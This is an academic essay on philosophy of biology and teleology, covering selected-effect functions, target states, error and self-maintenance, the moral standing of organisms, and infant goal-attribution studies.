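When 10 per cent of the birds are aggressive, they average 0.75 units and the peaceful ones 0.45, so aggression spreads. When half are aggressive, they average −0.25 and the peaceful ones 0.25, so aggression declines. At 25 per cent, both kinds average 0.375 and the shares stop changing. This example uses a loss of 4 units to reproduce the ratio seen in the wild. The real birds are more complicated, but their numbers balance for the same kind of reason.

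The selected function of the red-headed birds' hormones is to win nest holes. This doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds have red heads, or why both kinds survive. It may not even explain why there are any red-headed birds, because, judging by the models, a population of only red-headed birds would collapse. Whether the hormones have this function also depends on the birds' history. Suppose red-headed birds settled a new area with plenty of nest holes, and a few black-headed birds arrived later. The red-headed birds would do worse than the newcomers until they made up only a quarter of the population. They would never have had the advantage that the third condition requires, so their hormones would have no selected function, even though selection had produced the present ratio.

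Variable weather causes a related problem. Christie and colleagues compare a plant that leaves 1 descendant in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one with a plant that leaves 0.71 in either. The first has the higher average, 0.75. But reproduction multiplies from year to year, so after one good year and one bad one the first has 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 descendants and the second has 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.504. Some desert plants hedge against bad years by spreading their seeds' germination over several years. Explaining this requires both the years when it helps and the years when it leaves them with fewer descendants, but a selected function covers only the occasions when the trait did better than its rivals.

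*Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*, by Matthewson and Lean, introduces eight commentaries on the paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson replied that Christie and colleagues had misunderstood what a function is meant to explain. Philosophers have been asking for two thousand years how a trait's effects could help to explain its existence. Citing a partial or recent contribution to fitness is often enough to answer that question, even if the full explanation is more complicated. Okasha thought the problem less serious if evolution usually leads to a stable equilibrium.

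Garson's reply works fairly well for the finches in the wild. Winning nest holes partly explains why there are still aggressive birds, although not why they make up a quarter of the population. But Christie and colleagues anticipated a problem with this reply. If a partial contribution is enough, then other accounts of function can also count as explaining why traits exist, and even heart sounds might qualify, because stethoscopes have saved many lives. Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, likewise asks why we should single out selected effects from everything else needed to explain how common a trait is.

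The point about stethoscopes is weaker than it looks, because saving lives is not enough for selection. People with noisier hearts would also have to leave more children than people with quieter ones, and their children would have to inherit the noise. But a very small effect of this kind is possible. Kingsbury, who also defends the selected-effect account, argues that any degree of selection is enough to give a trait a function. On that view, heart sounds could acquire a function if there were even slight selection for noisier hearts.

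### Which depends on which?

Tugby concludes that functions depend on goals. In his view, Cummins counts too many effects as functions and the selected-effect account counts too few. He thinks that requiring a part to contribute to a goal excludes roughly the right effects. He treats selected functions as a special case, in which past contributions to survival explain why a trait is common now. Dong and Piccinini likewise say that selection can favour an effect because it is already a function.

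Dong and Piccinini were replying to *Selection is Inescapable*, in which Hundertmark and colleagues argue that the goal-contribution view can solve its problems only by appealing to past selection. One problem is how regular a contribution has to be. Dong and Piccinini suggest that it is regular enough if natural selection could act on it, but Hundertmark answered that this puts selection into the definition after all. He also asked whether any member of a type has to make the contribution. If none has to, a womb has the function of releasing eggs, because releasing them would be useful. If some must make it now, the epidemic is a problem again. Dong and Piccinini could require only that some members made it in the past, which would appeal to history but not to selection.

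If functions depend on target states, any fault in our account of targets becomes a fault in our account of functions. The ice in a stirred bucket would have the function of keeping the water at 0 degrees. Tugby might not mind this, since he allows that the water cycle and the rock cycle may have goals. A more serious example is the insect that lays its eggs on shiny car bonnets. If its target is a shiny horizontal surface, its eyes perform their function when they lead it to a car. Most biologists would say that the eyes are for finding water and have failed. Uncertainty about targets would also make functions uncertain. The example of the lamp beside the thermostat showed that the target was the sensor's temperature, but the person who bought the thermostat would say that its strip is for keeping the room warm. We can get the buyer's answer by counting her as part of the system, as we did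 with the doctor, but we can't do anything similar for the insect.

The opposite view is that goals depend on selection. A system's goal would be the state its parts were selected for bringing about, which is close to what Mayr meant when he said that selection had built the programs of organisms. This view excludes the marble and the bucket. It also implies that the insect's goal is water and that the goal of Ehring's bird of prey is killing, although the bird only ever wounds its victims. In both cases, judging by behaviour alone would identify the wrong state.

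But selection can favour a system for restoring a state only if some systems already restore it. The first kidneys to correct the amount of water in the blood did so before selection had favoured them for it. A defender may reply that restoring this state was not yet a goal, just as resistance had no function in the first resistant bacteria. The disagreement is then mainly about the word "goal", and we still need the idea of a target state to say what selection favoured. The defender can press the overbreadth objection in full against anyone who calls every target a goal. But this view faces the problem of the finches, because a state can result from selection even though selection favoured no part for producing it. It also implies that Levin's flatworms still have the goal of growing one head while they reliably grow two.

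It seems better to treat functions and target states as separate notions. Tugby reports that Garson distinguishes between asking why a trait is there and asking what it does, and several philosophers accept a different notion of function for each question. To identify a target state, we ask instead where the whole system goes after a disturbance. Experiments with a lamp can show this for Wright's plankton, but they can't show what the animals' changes of depth are for. Functions and target states are often connected, since selection has presumably favoured kidneys because they help to restore the water in the blood. But the finch population returns to a ratio of three to one even though no bird's hormones have the function of keeping it there.

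On this view, it is true that we cannot work out what parts are for from target states, but this objection only limits what the notion can explain. The objection that the notion is too broad is also less serious, because we can say that the bucket restores 0 degrees without giving the ice a function. The objection about error remains. The insect on the car bonnet and the flatworm with two heads have both reached their target states, and we cannot tell from this whether anything has gone wrong with either of them.

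## Error, and whether a system has a good of its own

Salt tends to dissolve in water. A grain of salt inside a plastic bag stays solid in a glass of water, but it has not failed at anything, whereas a falcon that dives at a vole and hits the grass has. An account of target states describes both by what they would do in a range of circumstances, so it has to explain why only the falcon can get something wrong.

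We can explain error partly by how far a system is from its target, which an observer can measure. If a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in most weather but lets it drop to 16 on one freezing night, it missed its target that night, because we can tell from the other nights that the target is 20. This works only for occasional failures. A system that misses in the same way every time has, by definition, a different target, as Ehring's bird of prey did when it only ever wounded its victims. Barandiaran and Rama also raise this problem against simply equating goals with attractors, since whatever state an agent ended up in would be its goal, so it could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. The test for regulation rules out death as a goal, but a system can still regulate toward a state that harms it.

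### A body that defends the wrong weight

Suppose a man has weighed 120 kilograms for some years and diets down to 105. He is hungrier than before, and his body burns less energy than his smaller size alone would explain. Over the next two years he returns to 120. Physiologists disagree about how closely bodies control their weight, and many bodies resist losing weight more than gaining it. But some bodies oppose weight loss this way, so we can treat 120 kilograms as this man's target.

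If a man's weight falls from 120 kilograms to 105 and then returns to 120, then by the definition 105 was a deviation and his body has corrected it. His doctor, who is worried about his heart, would call the return to 120 the failure. The doctor and an observer who studies target states could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether the return was a correction or a failure.

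The man's heart would be no safer if everyone in his town came to weigh 120 kilograms, so the target isn't wrong simply because most men's bodies don't defend that weight. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, explains that the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem rejected such statistical definitions of illness. For Canguilhem, health is the ability to cope flexibly with changing circumstances, and a sick organism tolerates fewer changes.

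This suggests a measure that refers only to target states. A target would be bad if defending it reduced the range of disturbances after which the system could restore its other targets. At 120 kilograms, for example, the man's body may be worse at restoring its blood sugar after a meal. But recovering from more disturbances is not always better. A tumour that survives every drug is more robust than one that doesn't, and nobody thinks it is better for the patient, so we would still have to say which recoveries matter.

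### Bedau's missing ingredient

Bedau thinks that accounts of this kind fail because they leave out the good. In his view, a system that returns to equilibrium is not goal-directed if its return has no value for anything. He begins by noting that a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, a governor benefits the people who use the steam engine, and temperature regulation benefits the mammal, whereas water running downhill, a marble in a bowl and a pendulum need not benefit anyone.

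Bedau then changes the marble example so that the marble's behavior benefits something. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance as long as a marble-like organ stays at the bottom of its bowl, and people who place a bowl on various surfaces and watch the marble to see how stable each surface is. In both cases the marble rolls as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Someone might object that the larger system makes the difference, not the benefit. Bedau replies that a solar system full of planets, moons and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would need to have a goal.

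The best reply for a value-free account is that Bedau added more than a benefit. For the organ to help the creature balance, the creature must shift its weight when the marble leaves the bottom, and it would fall over if someone held its legs still. The creature therefore compensates for disturbances, which nothing in the solar system needs to do. This explanation fits Bedau's first examples equally well, since the woodpecker, the governor and the mammal all regulate something and the other three do not. The measuring bowl regulates nothing, but the person using it might, for example by adjusting a table until it is steady.

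To choose between the two explanations, we need a case with regulation but no benefit. Benefit without regulation would not count against Bedau, because he treats value as necessary but not sufficient. The man's defended weight seems to be such a case, because his body opposes weight loss and this harms him. In a note, Bedau allows that a system can be goal-directed without actually being of value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be, but nobody intended this man's body to defend 120 kilograms.

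Bedau could say, as the doctor would, that the man's appetite and metabolism are really aimed at a healthy weight and are missing it. But this does not help us predict what will happen when the man next goes on a diet, whereas the claim that his target is 120 kilograms does. Bedau's argument therefore seems stronger about error than about directedness. We can find out what a system restores without mentioning its good, but we probably have to mention its good to say that it restores the wrong thing.

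### Markers and mistakes

*Mistakes in action* (2025), by a group that includes the philosophers David Oderberg and Christopher Austin, treats such a standard as part of goal-directedness itself. On this view, a goal-directed action has to meet requirements, such as happening when and only when the organism needs it. Blood, for example, should clot at a wound and otherwise stay liquid. But platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, respond to a short sequence of amino acids that reliably accompanies injury, rather than to the injury itself. The group calls such a signal a marker, and argues that markers start and stop goal-directed actions.

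Organisms can make mistakes because a marker can be present without the thing it usually accompanies. The amino acid sequence occurs in collagen, a protein in the walls of blood vessels. A fatty deposit that ruptures inside an artery also exposes collagen, and the resulting clot can block the artery and cause a heart attack. Mimicry also depends on markers, as when a bird that has learned to avoid wasps leaves a harmless striped fly alone.

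The lamp beside the thermostat showed a similar gap between what a system responds to and what its users care about. We can establish by experiment that collagen activates platelets. But to call the clot in the artery a mistake, we also have to say that the patient needed clotting elsewhere or not at all, which is a claim about what is good for the patient.

In other cases the standard is easier to find inside the organism. *Mistakes in action* discusses birds that build nests or learn songs before they need them, and so must practise and evaluate their work against a standard of correctness. A young songbird typically memorises an adult's song and later adjusts its own singing until the two match. The memorised song works like the setting on a thermostat, and the bird corrects notes that depart from it. But if the bird memorised a faulty song, it would practise until it reproduced the faults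 exactly, because comparing its singing with the memorised song can't reveal errors in the memorised song.

### Parts that keep one another going

Self-maintenance accounts try to derive such a standard from how an organism stays in existence. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich published an influential version in 2017, which Bich summarises and revises in *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024).

The account starts with constraints, which are structures that channel a process and stay unchanged while it lasts, as a pipe channels water or an enzyme makes a reaction possible. Unlike the pipes in a house, which do nothing to produce one another, constraints in a cell channel the processes that build and repair other constraints. When an enzyme breaks down, the cell can replace it only if other structures are working, and those structures depend in turn, perhaps through several steps, on what the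 enzyme does. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence "closure of constraints".

The whole system therefore has to act to go on existing. A rock lasts as long as nothing destroys it, but a cell that stops working falls apart, so the cell exists partly because of what it does. Mossio and Bich argue that this circular dependence gives the cell the goal of maintaining the conditions of its own existence. In their view, a system that merely settles into a final state, as the marble does, has no goal, because the final state is only an effect.

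The norm then comes from how the parts depend on one another. The heart should pump blood because the liver, lungs and blood vessels would die if it didn't, and the heart would die without them. As Barandiaran and Rama point out, the needs of the other parts also determine how fast the heart should beat at a given time. A feeble heart is failing by a standard set by its own body, so we don't have to ask what selection favoured or what an observer wants.

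We can also use the account to criticise a target. If defending 120 kilograms damages the organs that keep the man alive, his body is defending the wrong weight. But the standard is low. A man may live for decades with painful knees, and if the pain does not threaten his survival, a norm based only on continued existence gives us no reason to say anything is wrong with them.

Bich makes a related objection that the 2017 version leaves no room for a living organism to make a mistake, because a system either maintains itself or it doesn't. He also thinks this version leaves out most of what organisms do. For example, a cell does not make all its proteins all the time, and it produces ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy, from glucose when ATP runs low.

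His revision therefore adds regulatory control, in which some constraints respond to conditions inside or outside the organism and change how other constraints work. One example is a kinase, an enzyme that can switch other enzymes on or off when a signal molecule arrives. An organism with such controls can maintain itself in several ways and switch between them. It can also switch to the wrong one and later correct the mistake without dying.

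To explain what makes a response a mistake, Bich cites a definition by Jonathan Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, under which mistakes threaten actions that preserve, protect or promote an organism's welfare. If welfare just means staying alive, this is the same low standard as before. Otherwise, we still need an account of an organism's good.

### An infant reaches for the wrong box

Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea of self-maintenance from bodies to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition makes the next one more likely. They think a habit on its own resembles a parasite more than a subject. But an animal's habits depend on one another, and an action can strengthen or damage the network they form.

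They set three requirements for purposeful behaviour. The goal must shape the behaviour from the start, so someone who happens to find a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to find it. The behaviour must adjust to disturbances and obstacles. What happens afterwards must depend on whether the behaviour succeeded, so the agent moves on after a success but tries again, changes its method or turns to another goal after a failure. A broken washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme fails this last requirement.

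Their main example is a mistake that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described. An adult hides a toy at place A, and an infant between 8 and 12 months old finds it. After at least three such trials, the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. The error becomes more likely the more often the toy has been at A. Forgetting does not seem to fully explain the error, because infants make fewer errors if they search standing up instead of sitting, and they do not reliably make the error when they only have to look.

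The infant's later behavior is evidence that reaching for A was a mistake and not just a different action. Infants look at the people around them more often right after an unsuccessful search. They usually repeat the error for five to seven trials and then start searching at B. Barandiaran and Rama have also heard from experimenters that some infants go straight from the empty place to B. This would be the most telling observation, but they found little published evidence on it.

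They explain the error as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the goal of getting the toy. We can describe the same conflict using target states. If someone moves box A while the infant is crawling toward it, the infant changes course, so the box is the target of that movement. But if the infant keeps searching after finding the box empty, the target of the whole search is the toy. Reaching for A was a mistake because it led to the toy on earlier trials but no longer does.

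A value-free account can therefore allow for some errors, those in which one target normally serves another and an observer can test for both. The insect that lays its eggs on a car bonnet may not be making this kind of error. If it behaves the same way whether its eggs hatch or dry out, we have no evidence of a further target that it missed.

### Chemical cycles and short histories

Critics argue that self-maintenance accounts include too much. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, describes a chemical cycle in which molecule A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. He uses it mainly against an older theory by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined a living thing as a network of processes that produces its own components. Maturana and Varela excluded such cycles because the molecules need a container that their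 reactions do not make. García-Valdecasas thinks this may be arbitrary, since Varela also said that the process matters, not the materials.

The cycle keeps itself going, but García-Valdecasas argues that it benefits nobody, because the new molecules are not the ones that started the cycle and "the set of molecules" is only an abstraction. He similarly objects that defenders of closure of constraints show how the parts support one another but do not argue that there is an individual for whose sake this happens. He thinks an individual also needs a higher-order constraint that keeps the network from falling apart.

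Bich accepts that the 2017 version had no clear answer about whirlpools, or about the convection patterns that form in a thin layer of water heated from below. His revision excludes them because each has at most one constraint and nothing to regulate it. It would also exclude the simple chemical cycle. But if the cycle also produced a fourth molecule that slowed one of the reactions whenever C became too common, a flask containing just four kinds of molecule might have a goal, unless Bich added a further condition. He leaves it open whether an ecosystem could meet his conditions.

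Another objection is that self-maintenance accounts are historical, although they are supposed to find norms in an organism's present organisation. A heart is there because its earlier beats kept the body alive, not because of the beat it is making now. Bich acknowledges that his account and the selected-effect account use the same strategy, since both explain why something exists by its effects. In his account these effects occur within a single life, whereas in the selected-effect account they occur across generations.

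A defender can accept this short history. If a bacterium formed by chance, its parts would have norms as soon as they began to maintain one another, whereas on the selected-effect account they would have no functions until selection acted on its descendants. Reproduction is a bigger problem. In 2016 the philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez discussed traits, such as sperm, that do nothing to maintain the organism that has them but matter to the next generation. To explain what sperm are for, we have to follow their effects into the offspring. Artiga and Martínez argue that a self-maintenance account that does this becomes a version of the historical account. One could say that the whole line of descent maintains itself, but then the norm for sperm no longer comes from the needs of the animal that makes them.

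### Borrowed purposes

A thermostat regulates the temperature of its sensor, but this does not normally help keep the thermostat in existence. The philosopher Hans Jonas would have said that it serves a purpose without having one. Nahas uses this distinction against Rosenblueth and colleagues, Mayr, and others who modelled organisms on machines. A machine gets its purpose from the people who make or use it, so explaining an organism's purposes by comparing it to a machine relies on purposes that came from organisms.

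Mayr was partly aware of the problem, since he pointed out that a naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the torpedo's target. But Nahas objects that Mayr's own explanation, the genetic program, also relies on a comparison with a machine, because a program has a purpose only if someone designed it for one.

Jonas considered automatic controls that replace a ship's pilot. The controls may hold the same course, but he denied that they take over the pilot's purpose, because the pilot held the course only as a means to some further end. If the pilot was following orders, that end was the commander's. Jonas thought that we can stop asking for further ends only when we reach a being that has to act to stay alive. Rosenblueth and colleagues had compared the swinging hand of a patient with a glass of water to badly damped feedback. Jonas replied that we call the swinging a failure because the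 patient is trying to drink.

This is a good objection to using a machine to explain why a result counts as a failure, but it does not show that the machine lacks a target. Nobody who installed a thermostat wanted its sensor to be at 20 degrees for its own sake, yet the experiment with the lamp showed that the system restored the sensor to that temperature. The thermostat's target therefore depends on how it works, even though its purpose comes from people.

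A system made by someone else can also have a purpose of its own. Suppose chemists assembled a bacterium from bottled ingredients to break down spilled oil. Cleaning up the oil would be the chemists' purpose, but the bacterium, like any other, would need food and have to replace its worn-out parts. On a self-maintenance account, it would therefore also have the goal of maintaining itself.

### Having a good and mattering morally

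According to Bedau, something is good for a plant, roughly, if the plant has interests that do not depend on how much anyone else values it, and the thing promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a weed even if the gardener hates the weed, and even though the weed presumably has no attitude to water. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a constant supply of water, but the water is not good for it, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. Bedau admits that explaining this difference would take a theory of value.

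He adds that this sort of goodness is not specifically ethical. Water is good for the weed because it makes the weed healthier, which a botanist can check, and not because it is fair or just. If he is right, mentioning an organism's good does not make an explanation unscientific, though it goes beyond saying what the organism restores.

Bedau's view of value draws partly on *Respect for Nature* (1986) by the philosopher Paul Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised Wiener). Paul Taylor held that every organism, conscious or not, is a centre of purposive activity with a good of its own. He excluded ordinary machines because people had built their purposes into them. He did not think that we owe an organism anything simply because it has a good, and he argued separately that we should respect it, partly because humans belong to the same community of life as other organisms and are not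 inherently superior to them.

In *The good of non-sentient entities* (2013), the philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler argue that an organism that feels nothing can have a good of its own because natural selection has organised it toward certain ends. They also argue that there are no grounds for denying a similar good to organisms that people design in a laboratory. But if design can give an organism ends, it can also give them to an artefact. The parts of a car engine are there because of what they do, so oil is good for the engine in the same sense that water is good for a weed. Basl and Sandler recognise this as a drawback of their view.

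Someone who agrees with Paul Taylor could try to avoid this problem by basing an organism's good on self-maintenance. An engine does not make its own pistons, so it would have no good, while the bacterium made from bottled ingredients would have one. They would then have to account for the four-molecule flask and for sperm. They could instead accept that oil is good for the engine but deny that this matters morally. Basl later argued in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019) that plants and other organisms that feel nothing are like artefacts in this respect and have no moral standing either.

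Having a target, having a good and mattering morally are different properties, and a system can have some without the others. A stirred bucket of ice and water has a target, but nothing is good or bad for it. The man who weighs 120 kilograms has a good that conflicts with his body's target. If a patient's temperature control has failed, her body no longer restores 37 degrees, but a blanket may still be good for her.

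Sugar is good for the bacteria that cause pneumonia, but a doctor who knows this will still prescribe an antibiotic. Paul Taylor believed that killing the bacteria needs a justification, and he thought self-defence against dangerous organisms provides one. Philosophers who think that only beings with feelings matter morally believe that killing bacteria needs no justification. The two sides can still agree completely about which states the bacteria restore and what keeps them alive.

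## One notion for persons and for things that are not persons

A woman running to catch a train is heading for the platform while her body holds its temperature near 37 degrees. She chose the first target but not the second, and she may not know what the second one is. The definition of a target state covers both because it refers only to the states a system can be in, the disturbances it meets and the state it moves to afterwards. We can apply it without knowing what the system is made of or whether it is aware of anything.

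Rosenblueth and colleagues had already taken this view of machines and animals. They found that the two are built very differently, since animals are mostly protein and machines mostly metal, but they thought the same analysis of behaviour would work for both. They accepted that this might change if someone discovered a quality that only one of the two has.

### A cell, a thermostat, a firm and a person

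If someone moves a bacterium away from the sugar, it tends to drift back by changing how often it tumbles. A thermostat's heater gives out more heat in cold weather, and the room cools if someone jams the heater. Neither test refers to what the cell or the thermostat might think.

A firm is a less obvious case, because it consists of people who do think. Suppose a firm has twenty departments of ten people each, and every department head hires a replacement when someone leaves. If a rival hires away fifteen employees, the total falls to 185 and returns to 200 a few months later, though nobody in the firm needs to know the total or aim at it. A hiring freeze would prevent the recovery.

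A different disturbance shows that the firm's target is ten people in each existing department, and that the total of 200 followed from this. If the owners close a department, the total falls to 190 and stays there, because nobody is left to recruit for those ten posts. If the directors publish a plan to employ 250 people and hiring goes on as before, they intend a staff of 250, but the firm does not restore it.

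The woman's train also passes the tests. If her bicycle has a flat tyre, she runs, and if workmen have closed the footbridge, she takes the underpass. The description has to include the time, since reaching the platform at 8.20 is no use to her. A cancellation would help show whether the train is really her target. If she takes a bus to the same town instead, the train was only a means of getting there. If she goes home, perhaps she wanted to see the train itself, for example to record its engine number.

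Her body temperature passes the test too. She sweats as she runs, and a drug that stopped her sweating would let her temperature rise, just as locking the station gates would keep her off the platform.

### What intention adds

The woman set her alarm the night before because of a train that would not run until morning. She could represent an outcome that did not yet exist, and if she had misread the timetable, she might have set the alarm for a train that never ran. Preparing ahead does not by itself show this ability to represent an outcome. Her body temperature also begins to rise before she wakes, but it does so every morning, whether or not she has a train to catch.

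She could also have stayed in bed. A body has competing targets too, and in severe cold it cuts blood flow to the fingers to keep the chest and head warm, but nobody considers the two outcomes and picks one. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, describe someone who would rather do almost anything than clear the pinecones from his front yard, but does it because he thinks he should. They mention the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's well-known 1971 argument that people differ from simpler creatures in having desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. For Frankfurt, these desires about desires are what make an action someone's own.

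Suppose a friend phones to say that the morning's meeting is cancelled, and the woman stops running. The train is still there and nothing blocks her way, but she no longer has a reason to catch it. Aspirin can also change a target, as it does in a fever, but it works whatever the patient thinks about it, while the phone call works only if the woman believes her friend and understands what the news means for her plans.

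Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, point out that if we explain someone's behaviour without mentioning beliefs and desires, we can change it only by changing the physical situation, for example by putting something in the way. Once we take beliefs and desires into account, we can also inform, promise and plead. Heat from a nearby lamp can make a thermostat turn the heating off too early, but we can't prevent this by telling the thermostat about the lamp.

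If the woman knocks a man over on the stairs, he can demand to know why she was running. She can tell him, and he can reply that catching a train isn't worth a broken wrist. A doctor could explain her sweating, but nobody could ask her to justify it. Similarly, the firm's owners can defend closing a department or admit that it was a bad decision, but nobody ever decided on the old total of 200.

### Trying without restoring, and restoring without trying

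In 2012 the philosopher Michael Trestman distinguished explicit from implicit goal-directedness. Behaviour is explicitly goal-directed if it involves a representation of the goal. Implicit goal-directedness depends only on causes and dynamics. The behaviour converges on a result under varying conditions, whatever is going on inside the system. A biologist can often establish that an animal's behaviour is implicitly goal-directed before anyone knows the mechanism. Target states fall under implicit goal-directedness. Trestman thought that either kind can occur without the other, and simple cases support him.

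A man on a pavement throws a key up to a friend on a third-floor balcony. He is a poor thrower and would have missed from anywhere in the street. The key lands in a canal, and he goes home without doing anything more to get it to his friend. He intended his friend to catch the key, but he and the key did not tend toward that state. His arm may have corrected its own path as it swung, so the swing may have had a target, but that target would have been some position of the arm, not the key in his friend's hand.

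Targets without intentions are just as common. The woman's body returns to 37 degrees without her intending it, and the firm returns to ten people in each department even if no one has ever thought about its staffing as a whole. An intention and a target can even conflict in one person, as in the man who regained the weight he lost by dieting.

Intentions and targets still occur together often enough that one is evidence of the other. Intending something partly means being ready to try another way when the first fails, and this readiness tends to produce the persistence that an observer tests for. The woman's detour through the underpass is a reason to think that she means to catch the train, but it is not proof, since a lost dog might take the same underpass to reach its owner.

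### Why did the chicken cross the road?

Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" also attributes a desire to the chicken. If the shared notion of a goal is more than a philosopher's invention, people might be able to explain an action by its outcome without attributing a desire. Psychologists have looked for this ability in infants who are too young to talk.

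*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment with a computer animation. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them, until they lost interest. Then the rectangle disappeared, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight to the large circle. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump. They had already seen the jump many times, so boredom with it would have made them look longer at the straight path. A control group had watched the same jump with the rectangle out of the way, so they had never seen a need for it, and they did not look longer at the jump in the test.

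The group later found the effect in nine-month-olds but not in six-month-olds. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports a similar test with 24 twelve-month-olds. A helper removed an obstacle from another character's path, and the character then either went straight to an object or made a needless detour. The infants looked at the detour for an average of 17.3 seconds, longer than they looked at the direct approach. Individual times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.5 seconds, but the results were about 324 times more probable if infants look longer at needless detours than if they do not. In a companion experiment, infants of the same age gave no sign of understanding that a helper acts to make things easier or better for the character it helps.

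Csibra and Gergely think an infant can form such expectations by relating a movement, the state it leads to, and the physical obstacles. The movement makes sense as a way of reaching that state if it is the most reasonable one the obstacles allow. The infant can see or predict all three, and doesn't have to suppose that the circle sees the rectangle or wants anything. The infant can also infer an obstacle from a movement. *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* recounts that infants who see a shape make an apparently pointless jump behind a screen seem to infer that the screen is hiding a barrier.

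A moving shape does not have to look alive for infants to treat it as having a goal. In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) ran three experiments to test whether infants need to see the object start moving by itself. They concluded that infants do not, and that what matters is whether the movement fits the obstacles. Dogs may rely more on signs of life, as Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026) suggest in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*.

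The title of the 1995 paper refers to Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. In 1998, Csibra and Gergely argued that a "teleological stance", which attributes no mental states, would be enough to explain the results. They admitted that the looking times could not rule out the richer interpretation, because an infant who attributed a desire to the circle would also expect it to take the straight path. They proposed testing autistic children, who have difficulty with tasks that require attributing mental states. If these children could predict the circle's path as well as other children, the two abilities would probably be separate. Nobody had yet tried this with the circles.

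Csibra and Gergely hypothesize that children attribute beliefs later, when goals and obstacles alone no longer explain what people do. If a man searches an empty cupboard for biscuits, his search is reasonable only because he believes there are biscuits in it. They compare this step to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which gave negative numbers square roots. The old rule still holds, but it now applies to more cases.

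### Later doubts about the infants

Researchers have since questioned both the method and the idea that infants attribute goals before they attribute minds. Looking time and anticipatory looks can give conflicting results. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, infants repeatedly watched an agent disappear under a disc and reappear beside one of two objects. The experimenters then swapped the objects. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the agent went to the other object, as if they had expected it to keep the same goal. But while the agent was hidden, they did not look in anticipation toward the old object's new location. Either looking time reflects an understanding that comes too slowly to guide the eyes, or it reflects something simpler than an expectation about goals.

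The evidence about when children understand false beliefs is also mixed. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 two-year-olds to repeat a widely cited experiment, which had suggested that toddlers predict where a person with a false belief will search. In the replication, only about half the children looked to the right place even when they could predict the action without considering a false belief. The test therefore didn't measure what it was meant to, so the replication removes some evidence for early mind-reading without providing evidence against it.

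*Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports a positive result from infant experiments run over video calls. Infants saw one rabbit open the box that now held the toy another character wanted, and a second rabbit open the box where the toy had been. Infants spent 58 per cent of their looking time on the rabbit that opened the new box when the rabbits knew the toy had moved, and 57 per cent on the one that opened the old box when the rabbits did not know. The preferences were small, but their direction depended on what the rabbits believed, so some infants may already attribute mental states to others.

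Butterfill (2021), in *Goals and Targets*, asks why infants' own abilities seem to limit some of their goal tracking but not all of it. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested 152 three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things and pick them up. The infants looked longer at roundabout reaches than at direct ones when the reach changed an object on contact, but not when the person just picked the object up. So some sensitivity to wasted effort comes before any experience of reaching, though it is fragile.

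The experiments make it plausible that people can reason about goals without thinking about minds, but they do not prove it. The infants' notion of a goal also involves more than a target state, because they expect a direct route. A bacterium has a target even though it makes many needless turns on its way to the sugar. The circle on the screen has no target state. It follows a path that an animator chose, and if someone held a ruler against the screen, the circle would pass behind it without slowing down.

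### What "as if" claims

Adults make the same kind of attribution even more freely. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* recounts an experiment in which people watched a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Most described the shapes as human beings and told a connected story about them. Because people see goals even in drawings, we may be wrong to attribute goals to bacteria.

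Okasha asks whether a statement that attributes a goal to a living thing is literally true, expresses a human bias that scientists should get rid of, or is useful without being true. He argues that the answer depends on which of three debates the statement belongs to.

The oldest debate is about what directed processes have in common. Okasha suspects it may be only the way they strike us. He thinks the claim that they form an objective class is defensible only if they share something internal, most likely a representation of the end state, which need not be conscious. Similar behaviour is not enough, in his view, partly because people often pursue goals without persistence.

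This last argument works against an account that tries to include everything people do on purpose, but not against one that leaves out the man with the key. The members of a class also don't have to be alike in other ways for their membership to be a fact. Things that weigh more than a kilogram have almost nothing else in common, but we do not project their weight onto them. In the same way, it can be literally true that the kidneys restore the water in the blood.

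The debate about animal minds concerns goals that an animal represents. Okasha thinks some attributions of such goals are probably true. Scrub jays delay hiding food while other birds are watching, and piping plovers fake a broken wing to draw predators away from their young, adjusting the act to the predator's position and movement. Other attributions are mistakes. *Portia*, a hunting spider, makes long detours to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of it, and seems to scan the ground and plan a route beforehand, but experiments have shown that it follows a simple rule, turning according to whether it sees horizontal lines.

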